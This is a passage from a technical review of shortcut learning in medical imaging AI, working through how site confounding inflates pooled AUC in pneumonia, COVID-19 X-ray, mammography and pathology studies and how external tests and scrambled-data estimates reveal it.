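The pneumonia study published the figures needed for this calculation. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the reported pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, Mount Sinai had about 2,869 positive and 5,519 negative images, and the NIH had about 265 positive and 21,797 negative images. The shares and contributions in the table are calculated from these figures, while the two AUCs are the study's results for the jointly trained network.

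| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | AUC | Contribution to pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | not reported | |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.805 | 0.149 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.733 | 0.049 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | not reported | |

The network ranked only 79% of the within-site pairs correctly, and these pairs contribute 0.198 to the pooled AUC of 0.931. The other 0.733 comes from the between-site pairs. They make up 74.8% of all pairs, so the network ranked about 98% of them correctly. Even if it ranked every pair in the last row correctly, it must have ranked at least 98% of the pairs in the first row correctly.

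Zech and colleagues also tested the two single-hospital networks on the pooled set, so the same arithmetic works for them.

| Training images | Pooled AUC | Within-site AUC (arithmetic) | Between-site AUC (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.773 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.862 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Joint training raised the pooled AUC by 0.069 over training on Mount Sinai alone, and between-site pairs account for 0.067 of that gain. But the single-hospital networks also ranked between-site pairs better than within-site pairs, although they couldn't have learned from their training data which of the two hospitals had more pneumonia. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients were visibly sicker, or its equipment happened to raise the scores. Splitting the AUC by pair type therefore shows which pairs produced the gain but not why. The most likely explanation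 for most of the gain is that the jointly trained network used the hospital as a cue, since a similar network could identify the hospital almost perfectly.

The gap between the test sets is larger in false alarms than in AUC. For each test set, the researchers chose a threshold that detected 95% of the pneumonia images. The joint network then correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled set, compared with 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. Someone relying on the pooled result would expect about 29 false alarms per 100 images without pneumonia, but the Indiana test had 77.

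Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, recommend measuring performance within each centre and then averaging. They use the centre-adjusted AUC, which weights each centre by its share of the diseased patients. For the joint pneumonia network, this AUC is 0.80. They warn that the average can hide large differences, since an adjusted AUC of 0.70 could come from centres whose AUCs range from 0.55 to 0.85.

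A within-site AUC doesn't detect the harm when a model raises every score from hospital A by the same amount. The ranking of patients at A stays the same, but more of its healthy patients cross a threshold shared with other hospitals. Compton and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy partly because the AUC can miss differences in performance between sites.

### When no site has both classes

Under a complete split, λ is zero and every pair compares patients from two different hospitals, so the pooled AUC contains no information about how the model ranks patients within either hospital.

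The same kind of shortcut has come up in research on language models, where probes seem to predict early on whether an attempt at a maths problem will succeed. A probe can score well by recognising which problems are hard, just as an imaging model can by recognising the hospital. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed a published probe that reads the first few words or word fragments of an attempt. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUC fell to 0.496, which is chance. The original study couldn't make this comparison because it had only one attempt per problem.

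Other measures fail for the same reason. The centre-adjusted AUC requires every centre to have both diseased and healthy patients. Worst-group accuracy for two hospitals requires four groups, one for each combination of hospital and disease status, but two of them are empty. A model that identifies only the hospital classifies every case in the other two correctly.

Leave-one-site-out testing trains a model on all sites but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this for each site. With a partial split, this improves on random cross-validation because the model has not seen the test hospital and the AUC is calculated only from patients at that hospital. With a complete split between two hospitals, removing one leaves a single class to train on. If several hospitals supply each class, training is possible, but the held-out hospital still has only one class, so its AUC can't be calculated.

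Developers could still measure sensitivity at a held-out hospital with only diseased patients, but a model that calls every unfamiliar scan diseased would score 100%. The breast MRI networks described earlier did almost that. Developers could also hold out one diseased-only and one healthy-only hospital together and calculate an AUC, but this would again compare diseased patients from one hospital with healthy patients from another. The AUC could be high simply because all the hospitals with diseased patients use similar equipment.

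The minimum remedy is to add test cases from the missing class at one training hospital. Healthy patients from hospital A, scanned the same way as its diseased patients, allow a within-site AUC and specificity to be calculated there. A few dozen would be enough to expose a severe shortcut like the one in the two-feature example above, because that classifier would label nearly all of them as diseased. With 50 healthy and 50 diseased patients, a model that ranks at random would have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so a result well above that range is evidence that the model uses something other than the site.

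Measuring worst-group accuracy across both training hospitals also requires diseased patients from B. A full round of leave-one-site-out tests requires both classes at every site, but a single external test requires only one new hospital with both.

The extra cases have to match the existing ones in equipment and processing, and even cases from the same hospital may not. At Mount Sinai, the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand. If developers took the missing healthy patients from another department, they could introduce a new site signature and shortcut.

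### Reading an external result

An external test at one hospital contains only within-site pairs, so the fair comparison is with the model's within-site AUC at the training hospitals. The joint pneumonia network's AUC of 0.815 at Indiana is far below its pooled score but close to its within-site AUC of 0.79, so it ranked patients at Indiana about as well as it had at the training hospitals. Developers with a partial split can therefore get an early warning by calculating within-site AUC on data they already have. With a complete split, no site has both positive and negative cases, so developers can't calculate it, and an external test may be their first real evidence of what the model learned.

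When the score does fall below the within-site result, a shortcut is only one possible explanation. Lasko and colleagues divide the reasons for the drop into mistakes in the experiment, such as overfitting or leaked information, and real differences between sites, such as how common the causes of a disease are. They know of no experiment that measures how much each contributes.

A model may do worse on an external test because the labels differ, not because it learned a shortcut. Lasko and colleagues report that a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, did worse in an outside evaluation at least partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four large chest X-ray collections and found that performance fell substantially on the other three. Two radiologists who reviewed some of the labels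 in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for the study often disagreed with those labels. Some of the decline may therefore come from networks learning the labelling errors in one collection and being tested against different errors in another.

Some measures can also drop on an external test because the disease is less common there. Rafferty and Rajan found especially large drops in two such measures, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at every site would have an F1 score of 0.80 at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, but only 0.16 at the NIH's rate of 1.2%.

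A change of scanner alone can also make performance drop sharply. Lasko and colleagues describe a model that uses retinal scans to decide whether a patient needs a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% in the internal test and 46% on scans from a different type of machine. One part of the model outlined the layers of tissue, and another used the outlines to make the decision. When the developers retrained only the first part on the new machine's scans, the error rate fell to 3%. The second part had evidently learned something about the disease that still applied to images from the new machine.

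A model can also pass an external test while using a shortcut. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many X-rays labelled with that condition, probably at other hospitals too. Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect a collapsed lung may learn to look for the drain. Such a network could do well at several hospitals but miss patients in the emergency department who don't have a drain yet.

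*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a patient's position in the X-ray matches the diagnosis in every population available for testing. A model that uses the position and one that detects the disease then give identical answers, and testing at more hospitals with the same pattern can't distinguish them. That requires patients whose position and disease point to different diagnoses, such as a sick person X-rayed in the position usual for healthy people. An external collection that also took its positive and negative cases from different places may contain few such patients or none, and COVID-19 collections built this way can share a shortcut.

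An external score can also be high because the cases are easier. Lasko and colleagues point out that when a test set has many cases of a disease's more obvious forms, a model can score higher on it than on its internal test.

Lasko and colleagues think it is sometimes acceptable for a model to use the hospital as a clue to disease. They see no reason why a model should ignore such information if it can infer it, since radiologists want to know who ordered an X-ray and why. This is reasonable for a model that will serve the hospitals it was trained on, provided their real disease rates differ as they did in the data. It doesn't justify the shortcut a model learns when all the positive cases come from hospital A and all the negative cases come from elsewhere, because hospital A has healthy patients too, and the model would call nearly all of them diseased.

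### Estimating external performance without external data

Many developers have no external data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the external score from the training collection alone. They train a second model on scrambled copies of the data, with the pixels of each image in random order, or the words and letters of each text. Scrambling destroys anatomy and meaning but keeps the mix of grey values or letters. They assume that whatever the second model learns is a shortcut that won't work elsewhere, so they subtract its advantage over chance:

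```
estimated external AUC = internal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5
```

For a CT model of interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), this gives 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60. The actual AUC on scans from another department was 0.66. The table shows seven of the study's eleven comparisons.

| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
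|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Lung CT | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Another hospital | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | Another hospital network | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

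The first two rows give more evidence on pooling. When the researchers added the NIH collection to MIMIC-CXR, the internal AUC stayed at 0.85, but the scrambled AUC rose and the AUC on CheXpert fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

Ong Ly and colleagues report that internal scores were too high by 0.20 on average, while their estimate of external performance came within 0.04. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the second figure, but even without that cancellation the average error is about 0.05, still a large improvement. However, the estimate for heart tracings was off by 0.18, and for models trained only on CheXpert, the plain internal AUC predicted external performance better. The close match for lung sounds is weak evidence, because the external AUC could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 0.81.

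The method assumes that the mix of grey values is a shortcut and that the rest of the image is free of shortcuts, and neither is always true. Fluid in the lungs makes an X-ray whiter, so a model trained on scrambled images may learn some signs of disease. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the first assumption by running the scrambled models on scrambled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, so little of what the models had learned worked elsewhere, which supports the assumption. The second is more doubtful. In Dack and Dai's experiment, shuffling the pixels made an X-ray's source much harder to identify, so scrambling removes much of the site signature along with the anatomy. If a shortcut depends on a letter in the corner or the framing of the chest, the estimate will be too high.

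Under a complete split, the formula can't measure what the model has learned. If the scrambled model also identifies the hospital perfectly, both AUCs are 1 and the estimate is 0.5, even for a network that has learned the disease. A high scrambled score is still a useful warning that the data contain cues that make it easy to classify cases without learning the disease.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask

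Under the imaging checklist CLAIM, described earlier, authors should distinguish internal from external testing. Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction model studies, they should describe the evaluation data, discrimination (how well the model separates the classes), calibration, thresholds and uncertainty, according to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026). A paper could cover all five and still report discrimination only as a pooled AUC.

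In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. According to Ong Ly and colleagues' summary, the fourth principle is that training and test sets should not overlap and that developers should consider factors related to data acquisition and site. A random split by patient prevents overlap but does not address acquisition or site. Ong Ly and colleagues also note that no universally accepted laws govern machine-learning practice.

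A table counting the positive and negative cases from each site, for both the training and test sets, would reveal the problem. For the pneumonia study, four counts are enough to calculate the site-only baseline and the share of pairs that come from the same hospital. If each site had only positive or only negative cases, every row would contain a zero.

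## COVID-19 X-ray detectors trained on one source per class

Many of the COVID-19 X-ray detectors published in 2020 were trained on data in which almost every source supplied only positive or only negative cases. Few hospitals had released X-rays of patients with the new disease, but large archives of older chest X-rays were free to download, so developers took their negative cases from those. They often reported accuracies above 90%.

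### How the 2020 data sets came together

Most of the positive images came from a GitHub collection that Cohen, Morrison and Dao assembled from websites, doctors' uploads and figures in scientific papers. The collection held only 144 frontal X-rays when *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) reviewed the studies that used it.

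One of those studies combined 50 COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection with 50 healthy ones from a pneumonia collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle images were all of children, so a network could have separated the two groups largely by age. COVID-Net, one of the first and best-known detectors, used 183 images of COVID-19, 5,538 of other pneumonias and 8,066 of healthy people. Its developers reported 92% accuracy on a test set with only 31 COVID-19 images. According to Maguolo and Nanni, its healthy scans were also of children, so a later group added other images.

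### Rebuilding the detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained detectors in the same way to find out what such detectors learn. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Their Dataset I copies the usual design, with positives from the GitHub collection and negatives from the NIH's ChestX-ray14. They intended Dataset II as a fairer case, because the same research team published both of its collections and both came from the Valencia region of Spain. The preprint describes the four collections as follows:

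| Collection | X-rays | Patients | COVID-19 images | Front-to-back view | Women | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (Dataset I) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0 | 40.0% | 43.5% | 46.9 |
| GitHub-COVID (Dataset I) | 408 | 262 | 312 | 26.0% | 35.8% | 57.0 |
| PadChest (Dataset II) | 96,270 | 63,939 | 0 | 4.7% | 50.9% | 65.5 |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ (Dataset II) | 1,596 | 1,015 | 1,596 | 58.1% | 43.2% | 61.2 |

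In Dataset II, positive and negative images come from entirely separate sources. The separation is almost complete in Dataset I, where the GitHub collection supplied every positive image and only 96 of the 112,216 negative ones. A baseline that uses only the source site to predict the label scores above 0.999 on Dataset I.

The researchers used DenseNet-121, a standard image network also used in other COVID-19 studies, and put all of each patient's images in the same data split. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on unseen images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 on unseen images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. The first group lost about half of its advantage over chance at the new hospitals, and the second lost about 60%.

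DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to offer fewer shortcuts. A common region may make the patients more alike, but any remaining difference between the two collections is still a difference between positive and negative cases. PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and they cover different periods, during which imaging methods may have changed. Radiographers also used the front-to-back view, in which the X-ray beam enters through the chest, for more than half of the positive images but fewer than 5% of the negative ones. Predicting the diagnosis from this view alone gives an AUC of 0.77.

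### Other explanations for the drop

The researchers trained the older network AlexNet and a logistic regression that used features from a frozen DenseNet to check whether simpler models would avoid the problem, but the gap between internal and external scores did not shrink. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had little effect, while changing the data had a large one.

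The label might also have meant different things in the two data sets. Authors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, so the GitHub images probably had visible signs of COVID-19. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the new labels scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally. The external score rose by 0.04, less than the variation between training runs.

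Neither check rules out plain domain shift, since an image cropped from a journal page looks different from a hospital file. The researchers got more direct evidence by looking for the cues and then altering them.

### Finding the cues

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected a network's score. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray x with a reference X-ray x′ from the COVID-negative training images. It blends the two in random proportions and measures how sensitive the score f is to each pixel of the blend:

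```
importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ
```

The average covers many references and blends. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers replaced the top tenth of pixels in 100 images and confirmed that this changed the scores more than replacing random pixels did.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the L and R markers, whose style differed between the collections, or arrows that authors drew on the published images. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

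The researchers then used a CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate images from one group into another without pairs of matching images. It trains four networks together. The first, a generator G, learns to turn a COVID-negative X-ray into one that looks positive. The second, a discriminator, learns to distinguish real positive X-rays from G's output, while G learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Another generator, F, and another discriminator do the same in the opposite direction.

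With only these goals, G could turn every negative X-ray into the same convincing positive one. Training therefore adds a penalty if an image changes when it is translated there and back:

```
penalty = average |F(G(x)) − x| + average |G(F(y)) − y|
```

Here x is a negative image and y a positive one. The penalty encourages G to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what separates the two groups. Comparing x with G(x) then shows those differences in a single patient.

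The generators raised or lowered the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. On the translated images, the original detectors' AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 for Dataset I and 0.11 for Dataset II, so they usually classified the images as the opposite class. The detectors must therefore rely mostly on features that the generators changed. Because the generators changed lungs, markers and borders together, the test can't show how much each mattered.

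### Moving markers and shoulders

To test individual cues, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's estimated probability of COVID-19. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. They first swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. Then they copied the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to its top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. The probabilities in the table are calculated from the log odds.

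| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray with the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 1 in a million to 50% |
| Negative X-ray with its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.57 | 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% |

(The scores printed for the shoulder test differ by 6.47, slightly less than the reported change.)

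Any edit might change a network's score, so for each test DeGrave and colleagues also made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the new marker did. The reported p-values imply that only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did, and that four raised the score more than the edit in the shoulder test.

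Changing only a marker moved the prediction for one patient from almost certainly healthy to an even chance of COVID-19, which domain shift can't explain. But these are single examples, and the researchers had chosen markers that the saliency maps highlighted. When they swapped two markers that the maps had not highlighted, the log odds moved by less than 0.1. The shoulder result held up in a second X-ray, with a change of +5.42. The experiments show that the networks sometimes depend heavily on such cues, but not how often.

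### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Some of the external AUC of 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both data sets, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use sex as a shortcut in both. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and tested each on the data set it was not trained on. The AUC was at least 0.949, so networks can still recognise these cues in images from new hospitals.

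A cue raises a model's score on external data only if it points to the same diagnosis there as in the training data. Based on the counts in the table of collections, sex appears to have done so weakly, since the rule "male means COVID-19" has an AUC of about 0.54 in both data sets. The association with beam direction reverses between the data sets. Front-to-back images are less common in the GitHub collection than in ChestX-ray14 but far more common among the Spanish positives, so a network that learned this cue from one data set would do worse on the other. The association with age also reverses, since the positive patients are older on average in Dataset I and younger in Dataset II.

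Patient position is a better candidate, because it differs between positive and negative images in a similar way in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from position, and some of the lost half may be due to domain shift.

### Hiding the lungs

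Maguolo and Nanni instead hid the lungs by resizing each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covering the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet to identify which of four collections each image came from: the GitHub images, the NIH archive, CheXpert or the Kaggle images of children. To stop the network from recognising a hospital, they tried to keep all GitHub images from the same doctor together in either the training or the test data.

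The network distinguished the GitHub images from those in the other three collections with AUCs of 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. A detector trained on these collections could therefore reach similar AUCs without information from most of the lungs. With a smaller square, cropping and contrast adjustment, the AUCs were still 0.921 to 0.974. The network identified the correct source for only 88 of the 144 GitHub images. Its AUCs were high mainly because it rarely misclassified images from the other collections as GitHub images.

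For a fairer test, they trained the network to separate the GitHub images from two of the other collections, then tested it on unseen GitHub images and the third collection. The lungs were still hidden, so a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH archive left out of training, 0.62 with CheXpert left out and 0.36 with the Kaggle images left out, and the network classified nearly every image as COVID-19. It had apparently learned what the two negative collections looked like and treated anything else as positive. The Kaggle images, which are X-rays of children, looked even less like those collections than the COVID-19 images did, which would explain the score below chance. Leaving a source out therefore weakened the shortcut but did not make the test reliable.

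### Swapping the sources of the two classes

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested for shortcut learning by exchanging the positive images of two data sets to make two more. In BIMCV, both classes came from one image bank covering 11 medical centres around Valencia, and every patient had a laboratory test on the day of the X-ray. In COVIDxB8, a later version of the COVID-Net data, all the negatives came from one collection and the positives from five others.

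The researchers trained four standard networks on each data set and also tested the ready-made COVID-Net. Each test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images, so accuracy can be calculated from the reported precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) and sensitivity.

| Training data | Tested on | Internal accuracy (arithmetic) | Accuracy on the other test set (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
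| BIMCV, both classes | COVIDxB8 | 65–72% | 59–72% |
| COVIDxB8, both classes | BIMCV | 88–92% | 54–59% |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDxB8 negatives | Classes reversed | 96–98% | 22–40% |
| COVIDxB8 positives, BIMCV negatives | Classes reversed | 92–97% | 30–46% |

Harder cases or unfamiliar scanners could lower accuracy towards 50%, but would not push it far below. The networks also gave most BIMCV images the label that BIMCV had carried in training. Those trained on BIMCV positives labelled at least about 95% of the BIMCV negatives as positive, and those trained on BIMCV negatives labelled 92% to 96% of the BIMCV positives as negative.

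They were less consistent on the COVIDxB8 images, probably because that data set's positives and negatives came from different collections. After the reversal, those images came from sources the networks had not seen.

Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing. On COVIDxB8, internal precision stayed at 0.95 to 0.98 and sensitivity at 0.80 to 0.87, while both remained much lower on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues attribute the bias to overall differences in pixel values rather than to text or symbols. The result shows that a network can score well on internal data without the markers, much as Dack and Dai's network identified the source of X-rays from the heart and lungs alone. It doesn't contradict the marker-swap result, because a network may still use a marker when one is available.

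Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, also found a strong bias from the image source, even after isolating the lungs in the images. Their detectors still had an AUC of 0.9 when the COVID-19 test images came from a different collection, so the detectors may also have learned some signs of the disease.

### How many published models were usable

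In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for all papers up to 3 October 2020 on machine-learning models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. They judged that none of the 61 models was of potential clinical use.

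Of the 61 papers, 45 had a high risk of bias in patient selection. Some used children as controls, and many relied on public collections to which anyone could contribute images. Only 13 reported an external test, and one of those tests used a collection that contained the model's training data.

Roberts and colleagues assessed the written reports and did not rerun the models, so their review does not show how many models had learned to recognise the source. They also counted other faults, such as small samples and missing confidence intervals. They excluded most of the other papers for poor documentation, so the review also does not show how well those models worked.

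### Evidence that networks also learned the disease

The disease does leave visible signs that networks can find. The CycleGAN changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect. More evidence comes from COVIDGR, a Spanish data set that grades patients by severity. Maguolo and Nanni report that its developers tried to stop their model from learning features of the image source. The model identified 97% of severe cases, 88% of moderate ones and 66% of mild ones, but could not learn anything from patients without symptoms. A model that relied only on the image source should work equally well at every severity, though radiographers may also position sicker patients differently.

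Models trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same source had lower internal scores, but their performance fell less on X-rays from other sources. The BIMCV networks are the clearest example, with accuracy of about 60% to 70% on both test sets. After Dhont and colleagues hid everything but the lungs, sensitivity at the other source was still no higher than 69%. Detection is difficult partly because some patients who test positive have normal X-rays. The 11 centres in the BIMCV image bank may also have had different rates of COVID-19, so the labels could still be partly split by centre. An Italian team that collected its own 250 positive and 250 negative X-rays reported an AUC of 0.80 on a separate test set, and Maguolo and Nanni considered the team's design free of the source problem.

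Some later models did better. *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* describes a model trained on what appears to be one hospital's data, covering COVID-19, other pneumonias and no pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.952 internally and 0.859 externally, compared with external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 in DeGrave and colleagues' study, although the test images were different. Shortcuts are not inevitable in such data either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that networks trained to detect one type of image shortcut scored close to chance on one training collection.

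High scores on hard cases are difficult to interpret. The model in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* had an AUC of 0.925 internally and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. It also detected COVID-19 in 17 of 38 infected patients whose X-rays had originally been reported as normal, while none of seven radiologists detected it in more than two. The model may have picked up faint signs of disease that people miss, and its saliency maps highlighted lung lesions. But a network could produce the same result by detecting differences in where or how the images were taken.

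## The same design in mammography, pathology, eye photographs, sound and genetics

Researchers in other fields have used designs like those of the COVID-19 detectors under less pressure, sometimes within a single hospital.

### Outside cancers added to a screening programme

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested whether adding cases from the positive-only collections CBIS-DDSM and CMMD would improve a model for the Newfoundland and Labrador screening programme, which supplied all the negative cases.

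They took a network already trained on mammograms, kept its weights fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its features into a score. They tested each version on the same held-out fifth of the screening patients, and also ran tests that added unseen positive cases from the outside collections.

| Source of the positive training cases | AUC, screening patients only | Sensitivity, screening patients only | AUC, outside positives added to the test |
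|---|---|---|---|
| Screening programme | 0.737 | 66% | |
| Screening programme and CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 0.653 |
| Screening programme and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 0.651 |
| All three | 0.620 | 53% | 0.648 |

Adding positive cases made the model worse at finding suspicious exams in the screening programme. All three declines were statistically significant, although the test treated the four views in each exam as independent, which makes the p-values too small. The difference between 0.644 and 0.620 means little, because a fifth of the programme's 149 suspicious exams is only about 30.

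Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases drew the model towards recognising the source. The source was certainly easy to recognise, since a classifier using the same fixed features identified it with an average AUC of 0.9998. But the tests with outside positives don't fit this explanation. If w is the share of positive test images that came from outside, then:

```
mixed AUC = w × AUC for outside positives + (1 − w) × AUC for local positives
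```

A model that ranked images by source would place nearly every outside positive above the local negatives, giving an AUC close to 1 for the outside positives. If half of the positives came from CMMD, the mixed AUC would be about 0.82. The reported AUC of 0.653 would then imply only about 0.66 for the CMMD cases. CMMD is much larger than the local supply of suspicious exams, so it probably supplied well over half of the positives, which would widen the gap between the expected and reported AUC.

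The added cases may have done harm because they were clinically different. In the screening data, a positive label means an exam looked suspicious enough to recall the patient. The outside cases all had a biopsy, and many show obvious lesions. CBIS-DDSM also consists of scanned film, while the screening images are digital. A model trained on obvious lesions could well miss subtle ones, but it should have done well on the outside cases in the mixed tests, and it did not.

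Dilution could also explain part of the decline. Each training batch contained 20 positive images out of 80, whatever their source. For the original model, all 20 came from the screening programme. After the researchers added CMMD, only about three did, if the batches drew evenly on the combined positives. The model would then have had far less training on the kind of cases in the main test.

None of these explains the low scores on the outside positives. The study is good evidence that adding positive cases from elsewhere can make a model worse, but weak evidence that a site shortcut was the cause. The researchers did not test a correction, so their best model was still the one trained on the screening data alone.

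### Two mammography collections with different cancer rates

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* provides a clearer example, in which positive and negative cases were only partly separated by site. The researchers trained a network on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and from OPTIMAM, a British collection enriched with cancers. The test set had 102 cancers among 11,593 American screening exams (0.9%) and 590 among 1,880 British ones (31.4%). Ranking these exams by country alone gives an AUC of 0.88.

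They then trained a second network, sampling cancers equally from the two collections and doing the same for cancer-free exams. For a third network, they also removed diagnostic exams, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding.

| Network | AUC, both collections pooled | AUC, American exams | AUC, British exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Balanced by collection | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
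| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled AUC fell at each step while the AUC on the American exams rose. A developer who looked only at the pooled AUC would have chosen the original network, which was the worst at ranking women within either collection.

The researchers call the result in the first row the "AUC paradox" because the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC in either collection. The mix of pairs explains this, as in the pneumonia study. About 77% of the pairs in the pooled test set compare a British cancer with an American cancer-free exam. The published figures imply that the original network gave the cancer the higher score in about 98% of those pairs, but in only about 61% of the pairs that compare an American cancer with a British cancer-free exam. After balancing, these rates were about 93% and 84%.

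Balancing therefore removed much of the shortcut and probably made the network better at detecting cancer. The gain on the American exams is uncertain because they included so few cancers, and the confidence intervals overlap. A simple classifier could still identify which collection an exam came from using the balanced network's features, with an AUC of 0.692, down from 0.872. All the test exams came from the two institutions that supplied the training data, so it is unclear how the networks would perform elsewhere.

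The study also found shortcuts within a single collection. Some American images had text showing the side and angle of the view, and images without this text were about twice as likely to show cancer. A network trained on the text alone, with all breast tissue removed, reached an AUC of 0.691 on the American images. The researchers erased everything outside the breast before training the networks in the table.

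Diagnostic exams caused a similar problem, because 10.2% of the American ones showed cancer. The balanced network had an AUC of 0.903 on American screening and diagnostic exams together, but 0.861 on screening exams alone and 0.862 on diagnostic exams alone. Leaving diagnostic exams out of training removed about 2,600 American exams with cancer, yet the AUC on American screening exams rose to 0.882.

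### Tumour slides from many hospitals

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is an American public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides of tumours, together with clinical and genetic data. Many hospitals supplied the tissue. Researchers have trained networks on the slides to predict mutations, survival and other characteristics that pathologists cannot normally read from a slide. Many of them tested their networks only on TCGA slides.

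In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined six cancers in the archive. Each hospital usually supplied both positive and negative cases of a characteristic, but in different proportions. Tumour stage, for example, varied by hospital in all six cancers. Networks could identify the hospital from a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks that used patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the slide networks' performance.

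Even after software standardised the slides' colours, the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 with every method tested, including conversion to greyscale. To isolate the effect of staining, Howard and colleagues took slides from the University of Pittsburgh alone and gave some of them an artificial stain. When all the target slides had this stain, a network identified them with an AUC of 1.00, and the best correction lowered this only to 0.934.

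### Keeping each hospital in one fold

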